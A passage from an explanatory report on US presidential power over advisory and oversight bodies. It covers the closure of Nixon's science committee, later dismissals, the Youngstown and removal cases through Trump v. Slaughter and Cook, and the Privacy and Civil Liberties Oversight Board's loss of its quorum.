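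The official reason had some basis, however. The same plan closed the Office of Emergency Preparedness, which Nixon praised, and the National Aeronautics and Space Council, chaired by Agnew, whose vote had saved Safeguard. More than two years had passed since the hearings. Stever calls it simplistic to blame the missile dispute alone, given the committee's long decline and the mistrust that had built up under Johnson during the Vietnam War. Rockefeller gave two organisational reasons for a change, that departments now had their own scientists and that the science office had never fitted into the way the White House made policy. But his third reason, that the office had become loyal to the scientific community at the president's expense, repeated the complaint about dissent.

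Saving money explains little of Nixon's decision, since he expected to save just over $2 million a year by closing the science office and the space council together, and a committee that met for two days a month cannot have cost much. His plan to take military advice mainly from the Defense Department is more revealing, because Eisenhower had brought the scientists into the White House to avoid depending on that department. The most likely explanation is that Nixon was reducing his staff anyway, and that anger over the dissent decided which bodies he would not replace.

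Closing the committee could not silence the people who had embarrassed Nixon, since most had already left it or were speaking as private citizens. The closure's effect came later, as fewer outside scientists gained experience working on these questions at the White House. Such experience inside the government had helped Garwin and Drell persuade senators.

### Later closures and dismissals

Committees give advice all the time, so almost any closure comes soon after some unwelcome advice. To show that the advice caused the closure, it helps to know whether officials singled out one body or closed many at once, whether their stated reason fits the facts, and whether anyone else took over the work. The best evidence is officials' correspondence from the time.

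JASON is a group of academic scientists, at first mostly theoretical physicists, that has advised the Defense Department since 1958. It is not a government body and works under a contract held by a research organisation, which by 2019 was the MITRE Corporation. In March 2019 the Pentagon's research office told MITRE that it would not continue the contract, saying it now needed only one study rather than several. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, stepped in within weeks to keep the group going. JASON had also lost a sponsor in 2002, after refusing new members chosen by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. That dispute was openly about JASON's independence, whereas in 2019 the Pentagon gave only an economic reason, and no public document ties the decision to a particular report.

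In April 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the members of the Pentagon's advisory boards, including the Defense Science Board and the Defense Policy Board, because he wanted fresh thinking that matched new priorities. Lloyd Austin, a Democratic appointee, had removed several hundred board members in early 2021, after the outgoing Trump administration filled seats in its last weeks. Both men removed members en masse, which suggests they wanted friendlier members in general and were not reacting to one piece of advice. An incoming secretary is entitled to choose his advisers, but members who expect to be replaced by the next administration have less reason to think of their posts as independent.

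The Cyber Safety Review Board is a harder case to judge. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021 to investigate major computer intrusions, roughly as safety investigators examine plane crashes, and its members came from government and industry. In 2024 they published a severe report on security failures at Microsoft. They then began examining Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign that had broken into American telephone companies. On 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office, the acting homeland security secretary dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees, leaving the inquiry unfinished. He said he wanted to stop the misuse of resources and put national security first.

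The order covered every committee in the department, and no public evidence shows that it was meant to end the Salt Typhoon inquiry. Trump did have a personal interest in the inquiry, because the hackers had reportedly targeted his phone. The stated reason is a poor fit for this board, because its members were investigating one of the most serious foreign intrusions on record and the department could have exempted them until they finished. A week later, Trump dismissed the Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board.

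The evidence of retaliation is strongest at the National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts who write joint assessments for all the intelligence agencies. In March 2025 Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act, a 1798 law, to deport members of the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua, claiming that Nicolás Maduro's government was directing the gang. On 7 April the council's analysts concluded that it probably was not, though the FBI partly disagreed. The assessment became public in early May. About a week later Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, dismissed Michael Collins, the council's acting chairman, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof.

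Gabbard's office said she was removing officials who had politicised intelligence. Emails made public that month showed that Joe Kent, her acting chief of staff, had pressed analysts to rework the assessment so that opponents could not use it against her or Trump. The emails do not prove why she dismissed the two officials, and her staff alleged other misconduct by Collins. But the analysts had declined to change their main conclusion, and she dismissed their two leaders without clearing the whole council.

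| Body | What came before | Official reason | Evidence that advice was the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| President's Science Advisory Committee, 1972–73 | Testimony against Safeguard and the airliner | Smaller White House staff | Strong for a partial cause: two officials' recollections and a White House memorandum |
| JASON, 2019 | No single dispute | Only one study needed | None made public |
| Cyber Safety Review Board, January 2025 | Unfinished Salt Typhoon inquiry | Misuse of resources | None made public; the order covered all the department's committees |
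| Pentagon advisory boards, April 2025 | No single dispute | Fresh thinking | None made public; Austin had done much the same in 2021 |
| Heads of the National Intelligence Council, May 2025 | Assessment contradicting Trump on Venezuela | Politicised intelligence | Strong: timing, emails and the choice of people |

The motive for these dismissals made no legal difference, because none of the people removed had for-cause protection. By statute, members of the National Intelligence Council serve at the director's pleasure, so Gabbard did not need a good reason to remove its leaders.

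## The courts on presidential power over statutory bodies, 1952 to 2026

Congress gave the members of independent commissions a statutory claim to their posts, which the advisers dismissed by Nixon and Gabbard had lacked. It has also set procedures for many kinds of emergency. A president who acts against such a statute can expect a lawsuit, and the Supreme Court has two lines of cases on what he may do. One concerns presidents who claim that an emergency lets them act without Congress, and its leading case arose from the Korean War. The other concerns the dismissal of officials. On 29 June 2026 the Court let the president dismiss the members of most commissions at will, and national security played no part in the holding.

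### The steel seizure of 1952

Late in 1951 the steelworkers' union demanded higher wages, and the steel companies refused unless the government let them raise prices. Truman sent the dispute to the Wage Stabilization Board, a panel of labour, industry and public members that administered wartime wage controls. In March 1952 the board recommended a raise. The companies rejected its terms, and the union called a strike for 9 April.

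Robert Lovett, the defense secretary, swore that a steel strike would immediately endanger the national defense, since nearly all weapons needed steel. A few hours before the strike was due to begin, Truman ordered Charles Sawyer, the commerce secretary, to take over most of the country's steel mills. Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and again twelve days later, but Congress took no action.

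Congress had already provided a procedure for such strikes in the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947. The president could appoint a board of inquiry, then have the attorney general ask a court to forbid the strike for up to 80 days while mediators worked and the employees voted on the last offer. If that failed, he had to report to Congress. The act's drafters had considered letting the president seize plants and rejected the idea. Two other statutes did allow seizures, but on conditions that the government admitted it had not met. Truman's lawyers made the fair point that the union had already voluntarily postponed its strike for 99 days, longer than Taft-Hartley could have delayed it.

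The companies sued at once. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, decided on 2 June 1952, the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power had to come either from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. He found no statute that authorised the seizure. He also thought being commander in chief did not let Truman take private property at home to stop a labour dispute, because that was a job for lawmakers.

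All six justices in the majority wrote opinions, and later courts have relied most on Robert Jackson's. As Roosevelt's attorney general, Jackson had defended the seizure of an aircraft plant in 1941. He now sorted presidential acts by their relation to what Congress had done:

- When the president acts with Congress's express or implied authority, his power is at its greatest, because he has his own powers plus all that Congress can delegate.
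- When Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority, he has only his own powers. But there is a "zone of twilight" in which he and Congress may share authority, and in which Congress's inaction may in practice invite him to act.
- When he acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress, his power is "at its lowest ebb". He can win only if the Constitution gives him the power and also puts it beyond Congress's control.

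Jackson applied his three categories in order. Nobody claimed that Congress had authorised the seizure. Congress had not been silent either, since it had passed three statutes on taking over private property, and none of them fitted what Truman had done. Truman was therefore acting against Congress, and could win only if the power to seize strike-bound factories belonged to the president alone. Jackson found no such power. He was especially wary of the argument from the war, because Truman had sent troops to Korea without asking Congress to declare war. If that gave Truman more power over industry at home, a president could enlarge his own authority by starting a conflict.

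Jackson also denied that presidents have a general emergency power. He had looked at how other countries, including Germany before Hitler, handled emergencies, and concluded that such powers were safe only when controlled by someone other than the executive who used them. He suggested that the framers of the Constitution had suspected emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies".

Chief Justice Fred Vinson argued in dissent that Truman had only kept the mills running until Congress could decide, at a time when soldiers were in combat and Congress had itself committed to a large military programme. The majority held that even a real danger did not give Truman the authority he lacked, so they never had to test Lovett's word against the military evidence. The union struck for 53 days after the ruling. Some munitions production suffered, but the disaster the administration had predicted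 in Korea did not follow.

### Where judges defer

Judges have given presidents much more room when a statute is broadly worded or Congress has left a gap. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), an engineering firm was suing Iran's atomic energy agency for about $3.4 million. To free the American hostages in Tehran, President Carter had agreed to move such claims from American courts to an international tribunal, and President Reagan suspended them. Justice William Rehnquist found that an emergency-powers statute let the president transfer Iran's frozen assets, but no statute let him suspend lawsuits. He upheld the suspension anyway, because presidents had long settled claims against foreign governments and Congress had accepted the practice. He also described Jackson's categories as points on a spectrum. This helps presidents because Congress finds it hard to pass laws objecting to what they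 do, and its silence can look like consent.

In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), five justices upheld restrictions on entry from several countries, most of them mainly Muslim. An immigration statute let the president suspend the entry of foreigners whenever he found it "detrimental to the interests of the United States". Chief Justice Roberts declined to assess how persuasive the finding was. The challengers also cited Trump's campaign promise to keep Muslims out, but Roberts held that the order could stand if a security purpose could reasonably explain it. The government had based the restrictions on a worldwide review of how countries vetted travellers, but kept the report secret.

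Judicial deference can protect a weak national-security claim. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the widows of three civilians killed in a bomber crash asked to see the accident report, and the Air Force said that it would reveal secret equipment. The justices accepted this without reading the report. When the government declassified it decades later, it described maintenance failures and contained very little about the equipment. The widows had settled for less money long before. The same reluctance to second-guess the executive led the Court to defer on security clearances in the *Egan* case.

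Courts have been more willing to enforce explicit statutory limits, even in wartime. In *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), the Supreme Court ruled that the military commissions President Bush had set up to try terrorism suspects broke rules that Congress had written for military trials. He could not disregard those limits, whatever power he might have had on his own. Congress authorised new commissions within months, so the ruling delayed the policy and made legislators vote on it. In 2026 the Court also refused to read an emergency statute as authorising Trump's tariffs.

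In these cases, judges were reluctant to decide whether a threat was real but more willing to decide whether a statute permitted the president's response. A clear rule about who decides and how is therefore a board's best protection against a security claim.

### Removal from 1926 to 2020

The removal cases began with *Myers v. United States* (1926). President Wilson had dismissed Frank Myers, the postmaster in Portland, Oregon, without the Senate's consent, which an 1876 statute required. Chief Justice Taft, a former president, held that the Constitution let the president remove executive officers on his own. The statute did not limit the reasons for dismissal, but Taft wrote broadly enough to cast doubt on such limits too.

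Nine years after *Myers*, the justices unanimously ruled the other way in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*. Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission, without giving any of the causes listed in the statute. Humphrey died and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. The Court distinguished *Myers* by describing the commission's work as "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial", meaning that it assisted Congress and the courts rather than exercising executive power. *Wiener v. United States* (1958) extended protection from removal to members of a commission that judged compensation claims from the Second World War. The commission's statute did not mention removal, but the justices inferred the protection from the nature of the work.

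Later Courts kept *Humphrey's* but refused to extend it. In *Free Enterprise Fund* (2010), the Court struck down a double layer of protection against dismissal. Only the Securities and Exchange Commission could dismiss the members of an accounting board, and only for cause, and the Court assumed that the commissioners had similar protection themselves. In *Seila Law* (2020), it struck down protection for the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Boards with several members still seemed safe, and Roberts suggested that Congress could fix the problem by giving the bureau more members.

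### The Wilcox order

In early 2025 Trump tested that assumption by dismissing officials throughout the independent agencies, and members of at least eight of them sued, according to the Congressional Research Service. Two cases reached the Supreme Court together. Gwynne Wilcox had been a member of the National Labor Relations Board, which lost its quorum when she was dismissed and could no longer issue decisions. Cathy Harris had been a member of the Merit Systems Protection Board, whose powers the *Egan* case had narrowed. Lower courts ordered the government to let both women work while their lawsuits continued.

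On 22 May 2025, in *Trump v. Wilcox*, the justices suspended those orders without hearing full argument or overruling *Humphrey's*. They thought the government was likely to show that both boards exercised "considerable executive power". They also judged that letting a dismissed officer go on using executive power would do more harm than keeping a wrongly dismissed one from her work. They made an exception for the Federal Reserve, which they described as a quasi-private institution with its own history.

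The order made a large practical difference because a member who wins two years later may get back pay, but by then the board has made its decisions without her or made none at all. When Rebecca Slaughter's case arrived, the D.C. Circuit still thought *Humphrey's* bound it, since she sat on the same commission that case had concerned. The Supreme Court suspended her reinstatement too, and took the case before the appeals court had finished with it.

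### Trump v. Slaughter

The Supreme Court held, six to three, that Congress could not protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal at will. Roberts started from the Constitution's grant of "the executive Power" to one president. He reasoned that a president cannot execute the laws alone and so needs subordinates, who answer to the president only if the president can remove them.

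The Constitution does not mention removal except by impeachment, so Roberts relied heavily on the First Congress. In 1789 its members debated a bill saying that the secretary of foreign affairs was "to be removable by the President". They deleted the phrase because it might suggest that Congress was granting the power. They replaced it with a clause about who would keep the department's papers when the president removed the secretary, wording that assumed he already had the power. Roberts concluded that removal was as far beyond Congress's control as the pardon or the veto.

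*Humphrey's* had assumed that the commission had no executive power, but in later decisions the Court had classified suing offenders, writing binding rules and applying statutes as executive work. Roberts thought the old reasoning therefore no longer applied to anything, and wrote that if anything more remained of *Humphrey's*, "we overrule it". Slaughter had proposed that judges ask whether a particular protection from removal was reasonable. Roberts replied that this test would let Congress put most of the government, including much of the Justice Department, out of the president's reach.

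**What counts as executive power.** Roberts named three powers of the Federal Trade Commission: making rules with the force of law, investigating companies and judging cases against them in-house, and suing in federal court. Under his more general test, an agency exercises executive power when it "executes" a congressional mandate against private parties. A commission that licenses companies, sets their safety rules and fines them would meet that test easily. The test concerns the power that officials use, so it would not matter how technical their work was.

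**What the ruling leaves open.** Roberts declined to define the limits of executive power. He cited an earlier distinction between the power to sue and powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may only assist Congress. A body that studies a danger and reports on it, without power over anyone, therefore has a better argument for protected terms than one that can issue orders. But a president could reply that such a body belongs to the executive branch and reports to him. Roberts also left aside the Tax Court and similar courts, and functions traditionally outside the executive branch, giving the Federal Reserve as an example. Justice Thomas did not join this part of the opinion. The Congressional Research Service noted that the ruling also leaves unsettled the position of lower-ranking officers appointed by agency heads.

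The future of the commissions is also uncertain. In earlier cases the Court struck down only the unlawful protection against removal and left the rest of the statute in force, a practice Roberts defended in a footnote. Under this approach, the Federal Trade Commission keeps all its powers and the president gains control of them.

Justice Gorsuch concurred, but that outcome worried him. He doubted that commissions had ever consisted of neutral experts. Humphrey was a former congressman with ties to lumber companies that the commission had investigated. But Congress had given such bodies power to write rules and judge disputes, and a president could now coordinate all of them against a business or a person he disliked. If Congress wanted a power back, the president would probably veto the bill. Gorsuch wanted judges to enforce limits on how much authority Congress can hand over, including the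 rule that an agency claiming an extraordinary power must show clear permission in a statute. If his colleagues apply that rule to security measures, it would restrict presidents in much the same way as *Youngstown*.

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson, dissented. She argued that the majority had misread the debate of 1789, which she said was about whether the Senate had to consent to removals, not whether Congress could require a reason for them. She cited a 1790 commission that managed the national debt and included the chief justice, whom no president could dismiss from his judicial post. She gave more weight to practice since 1887, because Congress had written for-cause clauses into dozens of statutes and presidents of both parties had signed them.

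She also explained that the other protections mean little if the president can dismiss members at will. He can remove everyone who fills the seats reserved for the minority party, and he can end a seven-year term on any day. The Federal Trade Commission had only two members left when she wrote. Roberts's strongest reply was Hamilton's argument that a single executive lets the public know whom to blame.

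A footnote in Jackson's *Youngstown* opinion connects the two lines of cases. It cites *Humphrey's*, which Sotomayor noted was his only example in that opinion of a president stopped because he had acted against Congress. After *Slaughter*, a president who made the same dismissal in defiance of Congress would win, because the Court now treats the power to dismiss as his alone. Roberts did not question *Youngstown*, and cited it near the end of his opinion as proof that the president "is not all powerful".

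Sotomayor also wrote that, even under the old rule, the Court could have intervened if Congress had stopped a president from doing his own job in war or foreign affairs. A security reason could therefore have counted in favour of presidential control under her approach. The majority requires no reason, so a president who wants to dismiss a commissioner over a weapons or technology dispute no longer has to describe the threat, show evidence for it or persuade anyone that the commissioner is an obstacle.

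### What Cook decided about the Federal Reserve

The same day, the justices ruled on the case of Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whose term runs until 2038. On 20 August 2025 the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency posted a letter accusing her of mortgage fraud, which she denies. Trump demanded her resignation and dismissed her on 25 August, writing that he had "reason to believe" she might have made false statements. No president had tried to fire a governor before in the central bank's 111 years.

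Accounts of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026) differ. PBS's *Supreme Court says Fed's Lisa Cook can keep her job for now* (2026) presented the Federal Reserve as the one important exception to the president's new freedom to remove officials. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, described a narrow ruling that the administration had not let Cook argue her case. The opinion supports both descriptions. The justices voted five to four not to suspend the order that kept Cook in office, because the statute entitled her to notice and a chance to respond. Roberts also held that the governors' protection from removal is constitutional, because the First and Second Banks of the United States had similar independence and the early Congresses had approved of it.

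Roberts did not decide whether Cook had committed fraud, or whether fraud would be sufficient cause. The government wanted "cause" to cover almost any concern about a governor's conduct or fitness, while Cook wanted it limited to failings such as neglect of duty or malfeasance. Roberts rejected both positions and set a "substantial threshold", which depends on how serious the misconduct was and how closely it bears on the governor's work. WTTW's *Supreme Court Says Fed’s Cook Can Keep Her Job for Now* (2026) quoted his warning that the government's view would turn the protection into "little more than at-will employment".

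The constitutional part of the ruling is less secure than the procedural part. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the government had not challenged the for-cause protection, and Roberts addressed the question because Thomas raised it in dissent. Justice Barrett objected that the question lay outside the case and saw "serious tension" with *Slaughter*. Only Roberts and Justice Kavanaugh were in the majority in both cases, so the exception depends on their votes and those of the three liberal justices.

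The history Roberts used bears directly on security claims. Congress printed so much money to pay for the Revolutionary War that the currency became nearly worthless and George Washington feared mutiny. Congress then chartered a bank it did not control. In 1790 Alexander Hamilton defended the same design for the First Bank because private directors could resist "the temptations of momentary exigencies". On that view, a central bank most needs its independence during a war, which is close to what Allan Sproul and Marriner Eccles argued against Truman in 1951. A president who dismissed a Federal Reserve governor today for raising rates during a war would probably fail the *Cook* test, since he would be looking for what the Court called a "more congenial" replacement. Congress could claim the same historical protection for a nuclear or AI commission only by finding an equivalent from the 1790s,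 and there is no obvious one.

### Removing members and claiming an emergency

By dismissing members of most commissions, a president can now lawfully do much of what he once needed an emergency to attempt. If a commission is about to refuse something he wants for military reasons, he can dismiss the members who object and keep or appoint others who agree, and no court will review his reasons. The new majority then uses the powers Congress gave the commission, so in Jackson's terms the president is acting with Congress's authorization.

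*Youngstown* still limits the president at the next stage. The commission must follow its statute, hold any hearing required by law and give reasons that a court can review. If Congress requires a safety finding for a licence, a commission full of the president's allies still has to make that finding, and a judge can reject it if the evidence does not support it. The security claim is most useful here as a reason to shorten the process. The Administrative Procedure Act already exempts military and foreign-affairs functions from public comment on new rules, and lets agencies skip public comment when they have good cause.

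A harder case would arise if the president dismissed so many members that the commission lost its quorum, then said the emergency could not wait and told a department to decide. The Supreme Court has not ruled on such a combination. Opponents would argue that the president was defying Congress, which gave the decision to the commission, and that he had caused the delay himself. Truman lost partly because he had left a statutory procedure unused, and a president who disables one looks worse. The remedy would be to nominate new members, though the president's lawyers could answer that the Senate might take months to confirm them while the threat was immediate.

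The result would probably depend on whether some other statute gave the department emergency powers. If one did so in broad terms, the president would be in the same position as in *Trump v. Hawaii*, and judges would be unlikely to ask whether the emergency was real. If none did, he should lose under *Youngstown*, even if the emergency was real. His lawyers might then try a bolder argument from *Slaughter*, where Roberts wrote that officers like Slaughter "exercise the President's power, not their own". They could say that if the power is his, he may use it himself when nobody else can. But Roberts was explaining why the president may dismiss officers, and a court that accepted the broader argument would leave little of Congress's choice to have a commission.

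Courts can review an override only if somebody sues. The steel companies went to court within hours of losing control of their mills, and the case took eight weeks. A company that gets a licence faster because of an emergency has no reason to sue. Neighbours, states or rival firms may have one, but they must first show that the decision harms them. Dismissed commissioners used to be natural plaintiffs because they had a salary at stake and knew the dispute from the inside, but since *Slaughter* most of them have no claim to their seats.

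## The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, 2004 to 2026

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is the nearest thing the United States has to an expert body that oversees secret programmes. Its full-time chairman and four part-time members read classified files to judge whether counterterrorism programmes respect people's privacy and rights. They can report their findings to the president, Congress and the public, but they cannot stop a programme. Two former members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, were still suing to recover their seats in November 2026, months after *Trump v. Slaughter* had ended most such claims.

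### From White House office to independent agency

In July 2004, the 9/11 Commission argued that the government's new powers called for "an enhanced system of checks and balances" and proposed a board inside the executive branch to watch over civil liberties. Congress created one that year. Judge Reggie Walton of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia recounted what followed in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025).

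The first board was part of the Executive Office of the President, and the president could dismiss its members at will. In 2007 White House staff made more than 200 changes to its first annual report to Congress and cut a passage on anti-terrorism programmes that intelligence officials thought might raise civil liberties problems. Lanny Davis, a member, resigned over the edits and told a House subcommittee that July that members could not provide independent oversight while the White House treated them as its own staff. Congress restructured the board the next month.

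| | 2004 law | 2007 law |
|---|---|---|
| Place in government | Executive Office of the President | Independent agency in the executive branch |
| Senate consent | Chairman and vice chairman only | All five members |
| Term | None; members served at the president's pleasure | Six years; no rule on dismissal |
| Party limit | None | At most three members from one party |
| Presidential supervision | Stated in the law | Clause deleted |
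| Quorum | Three | Three |

The new board had no members until 2012. The watchdog group POGO noted that the Obama administration took nearly two years to begin naming nominees. The Senate confirmed four members in August 2012 and the chairman, David Medine, in May 2013.

Board members may see all relevant agency records, including classified ones. If an agency unreasonably refuses, they can complain to its head. They cannot issue subpoenas themselves and must ask the attorney general to subpoena anyone outside the government. They report to Congress and the president at least twice a year, include any minority views, and publish as much as secrecy allows. They need security clearances, which the executive could withdraw as it withdrew Oppenheimer's. In December 2015 Congress amended the board's statute to say that it does not entitle the board to information about covert action, which is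 secret activity abroad that the government does not intend to acknowledge. A president who ran a programme as covert action could therefore lawfully keep it from the board.

### The telephone records report of 2014

In June 2013 newspapers published a secret court order leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA). It showed that the agency was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. According to Free Government Information, thirteen senators asked the board for an unclassified report so that Congress and the public could debate the matter.

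Telephone companies sent the NSA daily records of which numbers had called which, when and for how long, but not of what people said. An analyst would start with a number linked to suspected terrorists, look up every number in contact with it, and then the contacts of those numbers. The government relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, under which the FBI could obtain business records relevant to an investigation. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears the government's surveillance requests in secret, renewed its approval about every ninety days.

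The members published PCLOB's *Report on the Telephone Records Program* (2014) on 23 January 2014. Medine, James Dempsey and Patricia Wald, a majority of three to two, concluded that Section 215 did not provide "an adequate legal basis" for the programme, in words that Techdirt (2014) quoted at length. They gave four reasons:

- When the NSA collected the records, they had no connection to any specific FBI investigation.
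- Nearly all the call records in the country could not be "relevant" to an investigation without emptying the word of meaning.
- The court's orders made companies hand over new records every day as they created them, whereas the statute covered records they already held.
- The statute let the FBI obtain records for its own investigations, and the NSA was receiving these.

They also thought the programme broke a separate law that forbids telephone companies from giving customer records to the government except in listed circumstances, which did not include Section 215 orders.

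The board's members and staff examined classified material, unavailable to outside critics, on the cases that officials cited as the programme's successes. They found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. They also knew of no case in which it had directly helped to discover an unknown plot or disrupt an attack. In one case, which concerned money sent to a Somali militant group, it had arguably helped to identify an unknown suspect, but he was not planning an attack, and the members thought the FBI might well have found him anyway.

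Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook dissented on the legal question. They considered the government's interpretation of the law reasonable and noted that the surveillance court had repeatedly accepted it. They would have kept the programme with tighter rules.

President Obama had announced changes to the programme six days before the report appeared. Analysts would need a judge's approval for each search. He wanted the government to stop holding the records but to keep the ability to search them, and he maintained that the programme was lawful. In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York agreed with the board's reading of the statute and ruled the programme unlawful. The next month Congress ended bulk collection in the USA Freedom Act. Telephone companies would keep the records, and the government would need a court order to obtain those linked to a specific search term.

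The board deserves only part of the credit. Snowden's leak started the debate, a panel appointed by Obama had already recommended that the government stop holding the records, and Section 215 was about to expire. But officials had defended the programme by citing attacks they said it had helped prevent, and the board could use the same files to contradict them. It could also publish its findings because the government had by then acknowledged the programme. Four of its members had been in office for ten months before the leak and had told the public nothing about the programme in that time.

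### The reports on Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, passed in 2008, lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each target. The surveillance court approves the general rules once a year. When an American writes to a target, the government collects that message too, and FBI agents can later search the collected communications for the American's name or email address.

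In July 2014 the board concluded that Congress had authorised this programme and that the intelligence from it was valuable. It thought that the core of the programme was constitutional but that some features, including searches for Americans' communications, came close to the constitutional limit. It recommended ten changes. In early 2016 it judged that the government had acted, or begun to act, on all 22 recommendations in its two 2014 reports.

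The board split again over its next full report, in September 2023. All the members wanted Congress to renew Section 702. Felten, LeBlanc and the chair, Sharon Bradford Franklin, also wanted a judge to approve searches for Americans' communications, but the two Republicans, Beth Williams and Richard DiZinno, disagreed. In April 2024 the House of Representatives rejected a warrant requirement by a vote of 212 to 212. Congress renewed the law for two years with new limits on FBI searches, but also required more kinds of companies to help with collection.

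The board's advice carried more weight against the telephone programme than on Section 702 warrants. A likely reason is that its members had found no security benefit in the telephone programme but all agreed that Section 702 worked. Legislators who feared an attack could accept the advice on telephone records without giving up anything the board considered useful.

### The removals of January 2025

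On 21 January 2025, the day after Trump took office, a White House personnel official emailed the board's three Democrats, Franklin, Felten and LeBlanc, asking them to resign within two days. Trump himself had nominated Felten and LeBlanc in 2018. They did not resign, and on 27 January the official told them their positions had ended four days earlier. When LeBlanc asked for a copy of the president's decision, the official replied that the email was the presidential action, and nobody gave a reason for the removals.

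Williams was now the only member, because the fifth seat was already empty. Franklin's time on the board would have ended on 29 January in any case. Without the dismissals, Felten, LeBlanc and Williams would still have made a quorum of three, so dismissing either Felten or LeBlanc was enough to leave the board without one.

At the time, the staff and members were working on a report about facial recognition in airports and a new report on Section 702, which Congress had to renew by April 2026. Felten and LeBlanc alleged that the sole purpose of the dismissals was to deny the board a quorum and keep Congress and the public uninformed. The dismissed members were the same three who had wanted judges to approve searches. But Trump had urged Congress to "kill" the surveillance act during the 2024 debate, so it is not obvious that he wanted to protect it from critics. He was also dismissing Democrats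 from other agencies. No public evidence shows which motive led to the dismissals.

### The lawsuit

Felten and LeBlanc sued in February 2025, but Franklin did not join them. The 2007 law does not say that members can be removed only for cause, so they had to persuade the court that Congress had implicitly protected them. Judge Walton agreed on 21 May. He noted that Congress had deleted the words "at the pleasure of the President" and the clause on presidential supervision, added fixed terms and a party limit, and assigned the board to review the executive branch. He concluded that members could not do this job if the president could dismiss them at will, and ordered the board to reinstate both men.

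The White House replied in Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025) that the president may remove people who exercise his executive authority. That was a strange description of members who can only study and advise, but the government had a stronger point about the wording of the statute. In the D.C. Circuit's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025), three judges suspended Walton's order on 1 July. They held that Congress must use very clear language to restrict removal, and that courts had inferred protection only for officials who judge cases, which the board's members do not. Following the *Wilcox* order, they also judged that reinstating the fired members would do more harm than making them wait.

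The full appeals court declined to reconsider on 18 July. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, the judges then paused the appeal until the Supreme Court decided *Slaughter*. A panel heard argument in November 2026. *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported that the two men's lawyer relied on the 2007 changes that had persuaded Walton. The panel had not ruled when the report appeared.

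Felten and LeBlanc have a stronger constitutional case than Rebecca Slaughter had, because the ruling against her did not decide the status of officials who only investigate and inform. Their statutory case is weaker, because her statute had a for-cause clause and theirs does not. They will probably lose on the statute, which would leave the constitutional question unanswered.

A court victory alone would no longer give the board a quorum. Felten's term had expired, and the extra year the law allowed him ended on 29 January 2026. LeBlanc's term runs until January 2028. If the court reinstated him and Williams were still serving, the board would have two of the three members it needs, unless the president nominated someone else.

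### What one member can do

A board without a quorum still has an office, a budget and staff with clearances. Its own rules, PCLOB's *Sub-Quorum Authorities and Operations When the Position of Chair is Vacant* (2024), date from October 2024, when it still had a Democratic majority. Without a quorum:

- The staff may continue projects that a full board began, and may still request documents for them. They may not take a dispute over access to the head of an agency.
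- The remaining members may unanimously approve a "Staff Report" on such a project, which must make clear that no quorum approved it.
- Any member may testify or advise as an individual.
- Nobody may issue advice or reports in the board's name, file its twice-yearly report to Congress, or ask the attorney general for a subpoena.
- If the last member leaves, the staff may issue no advice or oversight reports at all.

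Because the board has only one member, "unanimous" means Williams alone. Walton had warned that she would control everything the staff produced. In April 2026, less than three weeks before the renewal deadline, the staff published a report on Section 702 under these rules. Stewart Baker's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), which supports renewal, summarizes the staff's main findings. Nearly two-thirds of the president's daily intelligence briefings in 2025 contained information from Section 702, and the FBI followed the rules for searching Americans' communications 98.5 per cent of the time. These searches fell from about 57,000 in 2023 to about 7,400 in 2025, and the staff worried that agents had become too reluctant to make them.

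In Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026), critics said this was not a real board report. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology called it a "BethCLOB report". Their objection is about who wrote the report and does not show that its findings are wrong. But searches had already stopped falling by 2025, when they rose by about a third, from 5,518 to 7,413, and a divided board might have argued about whether agents were still too hesitant. In 2023 the two Republicans read the same files as the majority and published their disagreement alongside its view, but in 2026 no member of the other party could see the files or write a dissent.

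Losing a quorum is therefore close to abolition, and a president can cause this without asking Congress to repeal anything. The board has also lost its quorum through neglect. It had a single member from March 2017 to September 2018, and Congress renewed Section 702 in January 2018 without a new report from it. Dempsey, by then a former member, told POGO that the staff could only prepare background memos for future use. The 2024 rules let the staff publish, presumably so that a vacancy would not waste their work. But after the removals, the rules gave the one member Trump had kept more influence than she would have had on a full board. This can be more useful to a president than an empty board, because the report still comes from the agency Congress created to be sceptical.

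### Two bodies the president cannot dismiss

The chief justice selects the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's eleven federal judges for terms of up to seven years. The president cannot remove them, and unlike the board, they can refuse a surveillance request or order changes to it. They usually hear only the government's side, although since 2015 they have been able to appoint outside lawyers to argue against it.

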